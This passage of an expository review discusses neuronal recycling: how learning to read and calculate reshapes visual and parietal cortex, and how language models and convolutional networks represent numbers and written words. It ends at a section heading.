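The strongest evidence that words take territory from an older category concerns limbs, which hardly anyone had considered. Nordt, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development*, followed 29 children, aged 5 to 12 at the start, for one to five years and collected 128 usable scanning sessions. Each child saw ten kinds of picture, including made-up words, faces, limbs, headless bodies, houses and cars.

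On the left side, the volume of cortex that preferred words doubled, from about 500 cubic millimetres at ages 5 to 9 to about 1,000 at ages 13 to 17. The volume that preferred limbs halved. When the children were younger, the cortex that the word region grew into had preferred limbs and responded relatively weakly to faces, but by their teens it no longer preferred limbs. Reading had taken over cortex that favoured hands and arms, and the regions for faces had grown too.

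How much of a loss this represents depends on what "preferred" means. For each voxel, Nordt and colleagues calculated a statistic of the form

$$t_{\text{limbs}} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{limbs}} - \bar r_{\text{other categories}}}{\text{standard error}},$$

where $\bar r$ is an average response, and counted the voxel as limb-selective if $t$ was above 3. (Headless bodies were left out of the comparison, being too similar.) A voxel can therefore stop being limb-selective even though it responds to limbs as strongly as before, if its response to other things rises.

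In the growing part of the word region, the preference for limbs seems to have declined mostly because the response to words rose. The response to limbs did not fall significantly there. But the preference for limbs still declined when the researchers left words out of the calculation, so the growing response to words can't be the whole explanation. The response to limbs fell most clearly in the shrinking part of the limb region, where the response that rose significantly was to adult faces. In some children, the preference for limbs in that area gave way to a preference for words, and in others to a preference for faces.

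Nordt and colleagues also found lower selectivity for limbs and faces where selectivity for words was higher. This is weaker evidence of competition than it appears, because each score uses the other categories as its baseline, so a stronger response to words lowers the limb and face scores even if the responses to limbs and faces stay the same.

*Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* (Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 children aged 10 to 12 with 20 adults. It again found less limb-selective cortex near the word area in adults, although the difference in the right hemisphere was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It also examined the side of the temporal lobe, in a separate visual pathway involved in perceiving movement and social behaviour. The left limb-selective region there averaged 718 voxels in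 children and 357 in adults.

Reading is less likely to be the only cause of such a widespread decline. In Nordt's data, too, limb-selective cortex shrank on the right, where word-selective cortex did not grow. Both groups suggest that the cause may be a change in "visual diet", meaning what children look at day to day. Toddlers see many hands. In eye-tracking studies cited by Cohnen and colleagues, preschool children looked at hands in pictures of natural scenes more than adults did, while adults preferred to look at text. If children's cortex responds less to hands because they look at them less, reading may be using cortex that was already becoming available.

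Cohnen and colleagues point out that a change in what children see doesn't easily explain why the decline is stronger in the left hemisphere. They also cite a study by Dalski and colleagues, who followed children from before school until the end of first grade and found that limb selectivity fell in the word regions as word selectivity rose. That timing supports a link with reading, though starting school also changes what children see. Scans of adults who never learned to read would help separate the two explanations, because reading can't be responsible if their limb regions have shrunk as much as readers' have.

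These studies did not test whether teenagers are worse than younger children at recognising hands or reading gestures. It would be surprising if they were. Cohnen and colleagues note that people look at hands for many purposes, including working out someone's feelings and goals, so a single test wouldn't be enough to answer the question.

### A randomised trial

In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Jason Yeatman and colleagues randomly assigned 48 children of about five to one of two summer camps, to separate the effect of instruction from other changes that come with growing up. One camp taught letters, their sounds, and how to blend them into short words. The other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening comprehension without any text. Both gave 30 hours of teaching over two weeks, in groups of six with two teachers.

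Before and after the camp, the researchers showed the children faces, cars and made-up words, and used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to measure the magnetic fields their brain activity produced. They focused on the usual site of the word area during the tenth of a second around the first peak of the response. Before the camp, responses at this site did not differ significantly among the three kinds of picture ($F(2, 88) = 0.11$, $p = 0.90$).

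Children in the letter group improved more than those in the other group at naming letters and their sounds ($p = 0.004$) and at pronouncing three-letter nonwords ($p = 0.002$). The pattern of brain responses also changed differently in the two groups ($F(2, 133.2) = 5.23$, $p = 0.0065$). This change differed significantly between the groups for words relative to cars ($t = -3.12$, $p = 0.002$), but not for words relative to faces ($t = -0.82$, $p = 0.41$).

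Because the children were assigned to the camps at random, the researchers could conclude that the teaching caused the difference. But the difference doesn't look much like recycling. The letter group's response to words rose only slightly, and the rise could easily be chance ($p = 0.63$). Most of the difference came from a fall in the language group's response to words ($p = 0.006$), which no theory had predicted.

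Competition also predicts that the children whose response to words grew most should show the largest falls in their response to other pictures. In the letter group, however, changes in the response to words correlated positively with changes in the response to faces ($r = 0.48$, $p = 0.02$) and cars ($r = 0.40$, $p = 0.07$). A child who was more alert at the second session would respond more to everything, which could produce this correlation and hide a modest trade-off. Yeatman and colleagues therefore added 16 children who had taken the letter course without random assignment. In the larger sample, the response to words clearly increased, while the responses to faces and cars stayed about the same.

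The trial is good evidence against an immediate trade-off, but it provides little evidence about what happens over years. After two weeks, the letter group still had no significant preference for words at the site ($F(2, 42) = 0.79$, $p = 0.46$), so the cortex that reading supposedly competes for had hardly begun to specialise in words. MEG also blurs the signals of neighbouring regions, and the researchers couldn't separate the left face regions from the word area. The children saw no pictures of hands, so the trial couldn't have detected the change that Nordt and colleagues found.

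### Mirror images

Learning to read should be most likely to harm older visual functions that conflict with reading. A cup is the same cup whether its handle points left or right, and in monkeys, neurons in inferior temporal cortex respond similarly to an object and its mirror image. People learning the Latin alphabet have to overcome this tendency to treat mirror images alike in order to tell "b" from "d".

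Adults who never learned to read have trouble telling mirror images apart. In earlier work by Fernandes and Kolinsky, illiterate adults judged whether two pictures differed in orientation. They were right about 65 percent of the time when one picture was the mirror image of the other, and more than 80 percent of the time when one was a rotated version of the other, as "p" is of "d".

*A cultural side effect* reports a test of the opposite problem, whether readers have trouble ignoring mirror reversal when it doesn't matter. Kolinsky and Fernandes showed 47 adults two pictures of familiar objects, one after the other, and asked them to answer "same" if both showed the same object, whatever its orientation. The table gives the average response times in milliseconds for correct "same" answers, combining the experiment's two types of object.

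| Group | Identical picture | Mirror image | Rotated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 827 | 817 | 844 |
| Learned to read as adults | 679 | 706 | 747 |
| Learned to read as children | 599 | 622 | 637 |

Mirror reversal slowed both groups of readers by about 25 milliseconds and did not slow the illiterate participants at all. Because the groups differed so much in overall speed, the researchers compared them with an index,

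$$\text{interference} = \frac{T_{\text{mirror}} - T_{\text{identical}}}{T_{\text{mirror}} + T_{\text{identical}}},$$

which comes to about 0.02 for both groups of readers if one uses the averages in the table, and slightly below zero for the illiterate group. The people who learned to read as adults had never gone to school as children, so childhood schooling can't explain their result. Pegado and colleagues had already found the same pattern with pictures, strings of letters and invented letters.

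So learning to read does seem to impair the recognition of mirrored objects, but the impairment is small and relative. Readers recognised a mirrored object about 100 to 200 milliseconds faster than illiterate participants recognised an identical one, probably in part because illiterate people have less practice at timed tests. Readers also made no more mistakes with mirrored objects. The result didn't fully extend to unfamiliar geometric shapes. Mirror reversal of those shapes slowed all the groups, and only the error rates gave slight evidence that it impaired readers more.

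Learning to read does not remove the word area's tolerance for mirrored objects. Neurons usually respond less to something they have just processed, so a drop in a brain area's response indicates that it treats a stimulus as a repetition. In adult readers, the word area's response drops when a picture follows its own mirror image, but not when a letter or word does. The same small region therefore still treats a mirrored object as the same object, but treats a mirrored letter as something new. It is harder to tell whether readers have lost their tolerance for mirrored letters or merely override it. Readers probably respond more slowly to mirrored objects because they also register the change in orientation automatically and have to disregard it. Consistent with this, the participants who were better at telling mirror images apart made relatively more errors when they had to ignore the reversal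 ($r = 0.39$).

For letters, researchers disagree about whether readers unlearn the tolerance for mirror images or inhibit it. Inhibition would be a case of masking, with the old mechanism still running. A "b" flashed very briefly should then also activate "d", before the inhibition takes effect, and skilled readers should confuse the two letters again when something such as a stroke disrupts the inhibition. If readers have unlearned the tolerance, neither should happen.

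### Performance outside the laboratory's special cases

Broader tests of visual ability show less sign of harm. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* reports a study of 97 people from the same socioeconomic background, some illiterate and some with low literacy. Learning to read was associated with better object recognition, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. They suggest that reading may fine-tune the general mechanisms for recognising objects. A large developmental study of children by Santi and colleagues found no effect of learning to read on visual skills measured with standard educational and neuropsychological tests. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, an editorial discussing this result, suggests that reading may affect only the visual properties that conflict with it, such as mirror tolerance.

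Reading may also change how people recognise faces without making them any worse at it. Ventura describes literate adults as processing faces and houses less holistically, meaning they can more easily attend to one part and ignore the rest. *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* links literacy to a larger inversion effect, the difficulty people have recognising upside-down faces. The two results are hard to reconcile because researchers usually take a large inversion effect as a sign that someone relies on the relations between features.

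### What remains of the prediction

The revised recycling hypothesis of Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues holds that reading develops in weakly specified cortex and that learning a new category does not change responses that have already stabilised. In the French children, the voxels that became the word area kept their slight earlier preferences and gained a stronger response to words.

According to *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*, this version explains the face results by "blocking". The regions for faces are still growing when children learn to read. Words then take up cortex on the left that those regions would otherwise have expanded into, so the face regions expand more on the right. Readers lose nothing they already had. The original hypothesis predicted that the response to faces would fall as a child learns to read. This version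 predicts only that the response will end up lower than it would have been without reading.

Blocking could explain why literate and illiterate adults differed in the 2010 study even though face regions did not shrink in individual children. It fits the Indian study less well because, under blocking, adults who had never read should have had larger left face regions than readers. In Nordt's children, the face regions grew on both sides, slightly faster on the right, so any blocking was far from complete.

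The limb results are harder to reconcile with the revised hypothesis, because an existing preference did disappear. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* reconciles the two by noting that the voxels that became selective for words had been only weakly selective for limbs, or not selective at all. This explanation may be correct, but like Dehaene's law, it is circular unless researchers define "weakly" in advance.

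Repeated scans before children start school could define which voxels count as committed. Researchers would measure how strongly each voxel prefers a category and how much that preference varies between scans, then predict which voxels words will take over. If reading converted strongly and stably committed voxels as often as uncommitted ones, that would count against the revised hypothesis. If reading spared the committed voxels, people could learn to read with little damage to older functions because they have spare cortex, and a brain or network with less spare capacity might lose more.

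## Arithmetic in parietal cortex and in language models

Researchers studying reading mostly ask where in the cortex the new skill develops and what it displaces. With arithmetic, they can also ask which method a learner uses, because there are several ways to add two numbers. A person can count on from the larger one, work column by column, recall a memorised answer or estimate. How a learner already represents quantity may determine which method it ends up using.

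### An old sense of quantity

People can see that one basket holds more apples than another without counting either. Psychologists attribute this ability to an approximate number system, which infants have from birth and many animals share. Hauptman and colleagues point out that its accuracy depends on ratio. Telling 5 dots from 10 is as easy as telling 50 from 100, but telling 90 from 100 is harder. A common way to express this is that the ease of telling $n_1$ from $n_2$ grows with

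$$\left|\ln \frac{n_1}{n_2}\right| ,$$

which is 0.69 for the first two pairs and only 0.11 for the last.

Dehaene's *Mathematical brains* describes how Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller trained macaques to judge whether two displays contained the same number of objects. The monkeys did well unless the numbers were close, such as 4 and 5. Some neurons in their parietal and prefrontal cortex fired most for one number, such as four, and more weakly for its neighbours, three and five. Human parietal cortex has a map in which different sectors respond to different quantities.

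Dehaene claims that mathematics recycles this circuit, and that symbols let people overcome its imprecision. As evidence, he describes a study in which the thickness of children's right intraparietal cortex at ages three to six predicted about 10 to 20 percent of the variation in their mathematics grades at ages seven to nine. This result is consistent with recycling, but it could also arise if the region helps with attention or memory in general.

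André Knops and colleagues (2009), in *Recruitment of an Area Involved in Eye Movements During Mental Arithmetic*, looked for more specific evidence that arithmetic reuses spatial circuits. Parietal cortex also processes spatial information, and people often imagine numbers along a line with the larger ones on the right. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from posterior parietal activity whether someone was moving their eyes left or right. They then applied it, without retraining, to activity recorded during arithmetic. Its left and right labels distinguished subtraction from addition, whether the problems used numerals or sets of dots.

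The classifier was not trained on arithmetic, so addition and subtraction must produce activity that partly resembles the activity during eye movements. General mental effort explains this resemblance less easily than it would explain an overlap between two active regions. But the resemblance doesn't show that shifting attention along a number line produces the answer, since the shift could accompany a calculation that happens elsewhere.

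In a study published in 2016, Marie Amalric and Dehaene tested whether advanced mathematics uses the same regions as arithmetic. They scanned professional mathematicians who judged whether spoken statements about analysis, algebra, geometry and topology were true. These statements activated parietal and inferior temporal regions on both sides of the brain, while equally difficult statements about other subjects, such as history, activated different regions. The advanced mathematical statements didn't activate the mathematical regions in teachers of the humanities and social sciences, but much simpler questions, such as "How much is two times three?", activate them in anyone.

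### Recognising numerals

People have to recognise written numbers before they can calculate with them. A patch in the right inferior temporal gyrus, low on the side of the brain, responds more to numerals than to letters. Hannagan, Amedi and colleagues explain in *Origins of the specialization for letters and numbers in ventral occipitotemporal cortex* that researchers had long suspected such a number-form area existed but had trouble finding it with MRI, because air-filled bone nearby weakens the signal. Researchers found it using electrodes placed on the cortex.

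Digits and letters have very similar shapes, and only convention distinguishes them. Abboud, Maidenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *A number-form area in the blind*, therefore suspected that the number-form area's location depends on where it sends its output. They tested nine people blind from birth who had trained for 25 to 30 hours with a device that turns images into music. The device conveys shape through pitch and timing, and colour through different instruments.

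In the scanner, the participants heard the shapes I, V and X in three colours. Before each one, they were told whether to identify its colour, its letter or the Roman numeral it stood for. The sounds were the same in all three tasks, and accuracy was similar, between 86 and 90 percent. Only one region of the cortex responded significantly more during the numeral task than during the other two. It was in the right inferior temporal gyrus, close to the number-form area of sighted people.

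At rest, activity in this region rose and fell with activity in the right intraparietal sulcus, while the area that preferred letters was more closely linked to language regions. Sighted people showed the same pattern. Given these results, visual shape is unlikely to explain the number-form area's position. As with reading, though, connections measured in adults could result from learning the skill.

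Hannagan's group cites evidence from children that the separation takes time. Five-year-olds who could name letters and digits, but had not yet learned to read or calculate at school, responded equally to both at the site of the word area. The responses may only separate once children fluently connect letters and digits to different meanings. According to Dehaene, the specialisation goes further in mathematicians, whose number region responds almost twice as strongly to numbers and formulas as other people's. Their right hemisphere also responds less to faces. Dehaene doesn't know whether learning mathematics causes this or the difference was there before school.

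Graph reading may also draw on the parietal circuit. Ciccione and Dehaene found that judging a scatterplot's trend engaged both the region involved in judging an object's tilt and a right anterior intraparietal region that was also active in mental arithmetic. Activity in the second region, but not the first, was higher in participants who were better at reading graphs ($r = 0.46$). The researchers suggest that people first perceive the tilt and then interpret it as a relation between quantities. The overlap with arithmetic was only partial, though. In the voxels that responded most to trends in each participant, the preference for arithmetic over language fell just short of significance ($p = 0.08$).

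### The dispute over exact number

Ordinary arithmetic requires distinguishing 85 from 86, which an estimate can't do. Hauptman and colleagues accept that the approximate system contributes to mathematics, but they doubt that slightly modifying it could produce exact number. Children can estimate from birth but take years to learn what exact number words mean. Language also seems to matter. Pirahã, a language spoken in the Amazon, has words only for roughly one, roughly two and many, and its speakers perform some exact number tasks differently from speakers of languages with exact number words.

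The brain data also give reasons for doubt. A classifier trained to identify quantities from brain activity during tasks with dots fails on activity from tasks with digits. The two representations seem to be close together in the cortex but not the same. The intraparietal sulcus also isn't dedicated to number, since in some studies it responds just as strongly to tasks that don't involve quantity. Hauptman's group proposes that exact arithmetic relies heavily on a general reasoning network in the frontal and parietal lobes. The same network is active when programmers read code, which needn't involve quantities.

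Knops's classifier, which worked for both dots and numerals, distinguished operations, whereas the classifiers that failed distinguished quantities. This difference could explain the apparent contradiction between the results if adding shifts attention in the same direction in either notation, but "eight dots" and "8" have different codes. Recycling would then describe the spatial part of arithmetic well, but not how people represent exact numbers.

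The study of mathematicians doesn't settle whether mathematics relies on an inherited number circuit or on general reasoning. Its control statements were equally difficult, so effort can't explain the difference in activity, but judging a statement about history mainly requires memory, while judging one about group theory requires applying rules. A better control would be logic problems without numbers or space. If they activated the same voxels as mathematics, general reasoning would be the simpler explanation. If mathematics still produced more activity, the case for an inherited number circuit would be much stronger.

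### How a network can add with waves

A language model has to be exact too, and researchers can examine its method in more detail. When a number enters the network as a single token, the network looks up a list of values for it, called an embedding. Part of this list can work like a clock face. For a number $n$ and a period $T$, the pair

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

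is a point on a circle that returns to its starting place every $T$ numbers. Components like these are known as Fourier features. With $T = 10$, all numbers that end in the same digit share a point.

Take 37 + 48. Each unit turns the clock by 36 degrees, so after dropping full turns, 37 is at 252 degrees and 48 is at 288. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. The sum therefore ends in 5. Networks have no built-in operation for adding angles, but they can approximate it with products, since

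$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

The clock gives only the sum's last digit, so a 5 could mean 75, 85 or 95. A rough estimate is enough to identify the right one, provided it is off by less than 5. If another part of the network estimates the sum at about 83, the answer is 85, the only number ending in 5 within that margin.

Shorter periods make the answer stand out more. Suppose that the network scores each candidate answer $c$ by

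$$s(c) = \sum_{T \in \{2, 5, 10\}} \cos\frac{2\pi (c - 85)}{T} .$$

With period 10 alone, the correct answer, 85, would score 1 and 84 would score 0.81, which is close. With all three periods, 85 scores 3, 84 scores 0.12, and no number with a different last digit scores above 0.5.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found such a combination in GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it to add pairs of numbers up to 260, in questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." It answered 99.74 percent of new problems correctly. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the model's top prediction was often within 10 of the answer but rarely exact, and later layers refined the prediction.

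To test whether the waves caused the answers, the researchers removed some of the waves. Long waves carry the rough size of the sum, and short ones carry the last digit. Removing long waves from the outputs of the neuron layers reduced accuracy to 36 percent. The last digit was still right, but the answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Removing short waves from the outputs of the attention heads reduced accuracy to 78 percent, with errors smaller than 6. Accuracy stayed at 98 percent or higher when the researchers instead removed short waves from the neuron layers' outputs or long waves from the attention heads' outputs. So the neurons mostly estimated the size of the sum, while the heads mostly determined the last digit.

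### What pretraining contributes

Zhou and colleagues then trained the same network on addition from random weights, and did the same with GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights. They also trained a version of GPT-2-small in which the pretrained embeddings stayed fixed and all other weights started at random.

| Network | Starting point | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Pretrained | 99.74% |
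| GPT-2-XL | Random weights | 94.44% |
| GPT-2-small | Random weights | 53.95% |
| GPT-2-small | Random weights, pretrained embeddings | 100% |

The large network trained from scratch developed no Fourier features. It only estimated sums and was often off by one. The transplant is more informative than the difference in accuracy because it shows that the number embeddings alone are enough for the small network to learn exact addition, which it did from all five random starting points the researchers tried.

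But the transplant doesn't isolate the effect of the waves, because pretrained embeddings also group numbers by size, which could have helped. A stricter experiment would remove the short waves from the embeddings before transplanting them. If the network still learned exact addition, Fourier features in the embeddings wouldn't be necessary.

Two other pretrained models, GPT-J and Phi-2, used similar features without fine-tuning when given four worked examples in the prompt. Their errors were usually multiples of 10 (93 percent for GPT-J and 73 percent for Phi-2), as expected if they got the last digit right but the estimate wrong. By the definition used here, fine-tuning these models on addition would not count as installing the skill.

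### Waves that carry no digits

Later work has corrected two parts of this account. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes everyone who worked on the 2024 paper, found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained language model it examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. A count can't add, so the waves don't prove that a system has learned anything useful about digits.

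One of their constructions explains why. Place every number from 0 to 999 on a line at the position

$$e(n) = 5 \times (\text{last digit of } n) + B \times (\text{number of tens in } n) .$$

If $B$ is 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, well away from numbers with other endings. If $B$ is 31, the number 17 is at 66 and 21 is at 67, so numbers with different endings are mixed along the line. The wave with period 10 is equally strong in both cases, but a simple classifier can read off the last digit only in the first case.

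Fu and colleagues tested real networks with a classifier of this kind, scored from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave after training on the same text but did no better than guessing. The usable structure came largely from the contexts in which numbers appear. When the researchers swapped numbers between documents before training, the transformer's score fell to 29.

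This doesn't undermine Zhou's main result, because GPT-2-XL's embeddings scored 99 on the same test and removing waves had changed the model's answers. The correction applies to studies that infer a mechanism from waves alone. *Convergent Evolution* also compared two pretrained networks, one of which had been trained on text with every number replaced by a random one. That network had the waves without the usable digits, and it learned six-digit and nine-digit addition more slowly. It had also missed everything else that text teaches about numbers, so the lack of usable digits may not be the only reason it was slower.

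*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the embeddings matter, since adjusting imprecise embeddings to fit a model's own wave pattern improved its arithmetic. It also reports that the embeddings of one model, OLMo 2 32B, deviate from the pattern, so Zhou's account may not apply to every language model.

### When the task fixes the method

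The second correction is that transformers can learn the waves and the usable digits from scratch, with no pretraining on text. In Zhou's experiments, every number was a single token. Fu and colleagues found both features in transformers trained from random weights on numbers of up to nine digits, which the networks received in blocks of three.

This is because adding in blocks forces the network to compute remainders. To add 400,700 and 100,800, it has to turn 700 + 800 into 500 and carry 1. Every output block is a remainder after division by 1,000, and because 1,000 is a product of twos and fives, waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 are useful. When the whole sum fits in one token, the network doesn't need to compute a remainder. Networks trained on such problems learned different representations depending on the random start and the training algorithm, and none had usable digits.

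So pretraining isn't always necessary for this method. It matters most when the task can be done in several ways, as with Zhou's short sums. When the task requires remainders, a network trained from scratch learns much the same representation. Finding similar features before and after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning recycled the old ones, since the task might have produced them anyway. Telling these possibilities apart requires at least a comparison with a network trained from scratch.

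### Adding months in base 10

A stronger sign of inheritance would be a network that uses an old method where another would suit the task better. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a case in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, where moving six steps from August would lead directly to February.

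Activation patching showed this in both directions. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The model used the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons, for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition.

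Adding first and then converting the sum to a month leads to errors. For steps of up to a year, the model was right 82 percent of the time, and most of its mistakes were on questions that went past December. When its answer was wrong, it had often computed the correct sum but failed to convert it to a month. Patching from questions such as "twenty months after October" into an addition prompt produced the right total, in this case 30, in 63 percent of attempts.

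The model already had a working decimal adder, which is a likelier reason it doesn't use a 12-month clock than a lack of the necessary representations. In *Convergent Evolution*, the classifier could read a number's remainder after division by 3 almost perfectly, and by 4 fairly well, in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Together these remainders give the number's place in a cycle of 12. The existing circuit seems to have determined the method more than the existing representation did.

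The errors suggest an older method, as do the errors people make when fitting lines to scatterplots. But the result for months comes from prompting a single model. Fine-tuning that model on questions that pass December would show whether training improves the conversion step or builds a 12-month clock. Only the clock would mean that the model had stopped using its inherited method.

### Rough size and exact digits

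The brain and the network inherit almost opposite things. Evolution gives people a rough sense of size, and they need symbols and years of practice to become exact. Without pretraining, GPT-2-XL learned rough size from the addition problems alone but didn't get the last digit exactly right. Pretraining gave it a representation precise enough for the task, so that representation could determine its method. People's inherited sense of size is only approximate, so it can influence how they calculate, for instance by linking addition with the right side of space, but it doesn't supply the whole procedure.

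The representations also have different origins. The approximate number system is far older than numerals, whereas a language model learns its number features from text containing base-10 numerals and some sums. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary addition is therefore closer to extra practice than to giving an old circuit a new use.

Addition in an unfamiliar base would be a fairer test. Transformers that Fu and colleagues trained from scratch on base-15 addition learned remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, as the task required. Nobody in these studies fine-tuned a pretrained model on the same problems. If a pretrained model learned the new remainders as readily as a network trained from scratch, its earlier training on decimal numbers would hardly matter. If it instead converted the numbers to base 10, added them and converted back, as Llama does with months, the inherited circuit would have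 determined the method even though the task favoured another.

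## An image-recognition network retrained to read

Neuronal recycling and fine-tuning become the same procedure when a network that recognises pictures is retrained to read. In *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words*, Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to categorise pictures and then retrained it to recognise written words. Cohen and Dehaene, who proposed neuronal recycling, co-wrote the paper, and the network is a working version of their idea.

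In *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons*, Hannagan, Ziegler and colleagues (2014) had already trained networks on written words. They gave the networks the word-or-nonword task that baboons had learned, with the same strings and rewards in the same order, and the networks could then sort words that were new to them. The 2021 network had a much harder task than sorting strings into two groups, because it had to recognise each of a thousand words.

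### Objects first, then words

A convolutional network, a common design in computer vision, learned both skills. Each unit in an early layer responds to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, in a small patch of the picture, and the layer detects the same patterns across the whole picture. Between layers, an operation called pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. Later units therefore respond to larger and more complex shapes and depend less on exactly where a shape is.

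Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) extended the work to five languages with the network CORnet-Z in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*. Its main layers, V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferior temporal cortex), are named after areas in the ventral visual pathway. A further layer of 512 units averages the IT responses over the whole picture and feeds the outputs, one for each category.

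The researchers first trained the network for 50 passes on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They call the result an illiterate network. They then added 1,000 outputs for words and retrained the whole network for 30 passes on the photographs together with 1.3 million pictures of words. The words varied in position, size, font and, for English and French, case. On fonts not used in training, the networks' accuracy ranged from 87.5 percent for English words to 95.5 percent for Telugu.

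### Biased connections

Hannagan and colleagues also tested the biased connectivity hypothesis, which attributes the word area's position to connections with language regions that exist before a person learns to read. *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), from CEA, the French research organisation behind the study, describes two versions of the network. In one, every unit in the last layer before the outputs connected to every output. In the other, only some of those units connected to the word outputs, like a patch of cortex with good connections to language areas.

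With $h_i$ for the activity of unit $i$ and $S$ for the subset, the score for a word $w$ in the biased version is

$$z_w = b_w + \sum_{i \in S} W_{wi} h_i .$$

A unit outside $S$ doesn't appear in this sum, so changing its response can't raise the word's score. Training therefore does little to turn that unit into a word detector, and word-selective units should develop inside $S$ wherever the researchers put $S$.

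The model reproduced many properties of the word area, particularly with the biased connections. So connections can be enough to determine where reading develops, at least in a network. This makes the similar proposal about newborns' brains more plausible. The result is weaker evidence for recycling, because the connections could explain the location regardless of what the units did before.

Researchers could use this set-up to compare two sites with the same connections but different older functions, which is hard to do in the brain. They would connect the word outputs to units that already respond well to line junctions in one copy of the network, and to the same number of units that don't in another copy. Then they would see which copy learned faster.

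### The units that respond to words

Agrawal and Dehaene left all the connections in place, and specialised units developed anyway. They counted a unit as word-selective if its response to words exceeded its response to faces, houses, bodies and tools by three standard deviations. Illiterate networks had an average of 4.2 such units in the 512-unit layer, while literate networks had 40 to 100. Nearly all the word-selective units must therefore have been selective for something else, or for nothing in particular, before the networks learned to read.

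Many more units responded to the script in the training set than to other scripts, but responses to unfamiliar scripts also increased. The English network had more units selective for Malayalam than for Chinese, presumably because English and Malayalam both have rounded letters.

In bilingual readers, some patches of cortex respond specifically to Chinese characters, while French and English activate the same patches. Networks trained on two languages help explain this difference. In the English–French network, almost every unit selective for one language also responded to the other. In the English–Chinese network, a quarter of the units selective for Chinese did not respond to English. These networks had no information about pronunciation, so the appearance of the scripts must be enough to produce some separation.

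To test whether the network needs the word units to read, Hannagan and colleagues lesioned them, disabling those units alone. This specifically impaired reading, much as damage to the word area does in people. Part of this result follows from how the units were chosen, because units that hardly respond to objects can't contribute much to recognising them. The loss of reading is more informative, because the rest of the layer still worked but evidently couldn't make up for the missing units.

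### How the network tells FORM from FROM

FORM and FROM differ only in the order of the O and the R. To tell them apart, a network has to register where those letters are within the word, even though the word may be anywhere in the picture.

Agrawal and Dehaene first worked out what each word unit encodes, by fitting its responses with

$$r(w) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{26} \sum_{p=1}^{8} \beta_{\ell p}\, x_{\ell p}(w),$$

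where $x_{\ell p}(w)$ is 1 if the word $w$ has letter $\ell$ in position $p$, and 0 otherwise. This accounted for much of the variation, so a unit's response is roughly a sum of contributions from single letters in particular positions. The fit was best when the researchers counted positions from both ends of the word. Counted this way, FORM has an O second from the start and an R second from the end, and FROM has them the other way round. A unit tuned to an O second from the start will respond to FORM more than to FROM.

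The researchers showed the network strings such as "xoxx" to trace how it computes these positions. They varied where the string appeared in the picture and where the "o" appeared in the string. The table gives the share of units in the French network that responded to a letter at a fixed place in the picture, and the share that responded to a letter at a fixed place in the word. The remaining units responded to their letter anywhere, or had mixed preferences.

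| Layer | Fixed place in the picture | Fixed place in the word |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 100% | None |
| V2 | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| V4 | 56% | 11.8% |
| IT | 20.8% | 37.3% |
| Final 512 units | 3.4% | 83.1% |

The change starts with V2 units that respond to a letter next to a blank. Agrawal and Dehaene call these "space bigrams", since a bigram is a pair of characters and one of these is a space. One V2 unit seemed to prefer a J at the start of a word. When the researchers put blanks between the letters, as in "x o x", the unit also responded to a J later in the string, because that J now had a blank before it. IT units that preferred the first letter still did so in spaced strings, so they were encoding its position in the word.

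IT units do this by combining the responses of many V4 units. For example, a unit tuned to an O in the middle of a word receives excitation from V4 units that detect the O at various places, and inhibition from V4 units that detect letters next to a blank. It can therefore respond to the O in FORM but not to the O in OPEN.

That doesn't yet separate FORM from FROM, because the O is in the middle of both. But only one letter separates the O from the blank on the left in FORM, and from the blank on the right in FROM. Some lower units respond to a blank at a certain distance to one side, which gives later layers the information to tell the two words apart.

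The resulting code is more precise at the ends of a word than in the middle. This would explain why people can still read words with jumbled middle letters, and probably also why they sometimes misread "form" as "from".

There is some evidence for a similar code in animals. In the conference talk *Distilling the neural code of invariant visual word recognition*, Agrawal describes recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques trained on letter tasks. Most of the neurons encoded where a letter was in the visual field, but some encoded its position in the string. This mixture is more like the network's middle layers than its last layer.

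Even in the network's last layer, a few units still depend on a letter's position in the picture, although the task doesn't require it. The human word area retains similar information. Hannagan and Grainger (2013), in *The Lazy Visual Word Form Area*, explained this with a simpler network. It started with location information and, as it learned words, suppressed only as much of it as the task required. If that is right, some traces of an older function may persist simply because they do no harm.

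### Word units on a simulated cortex

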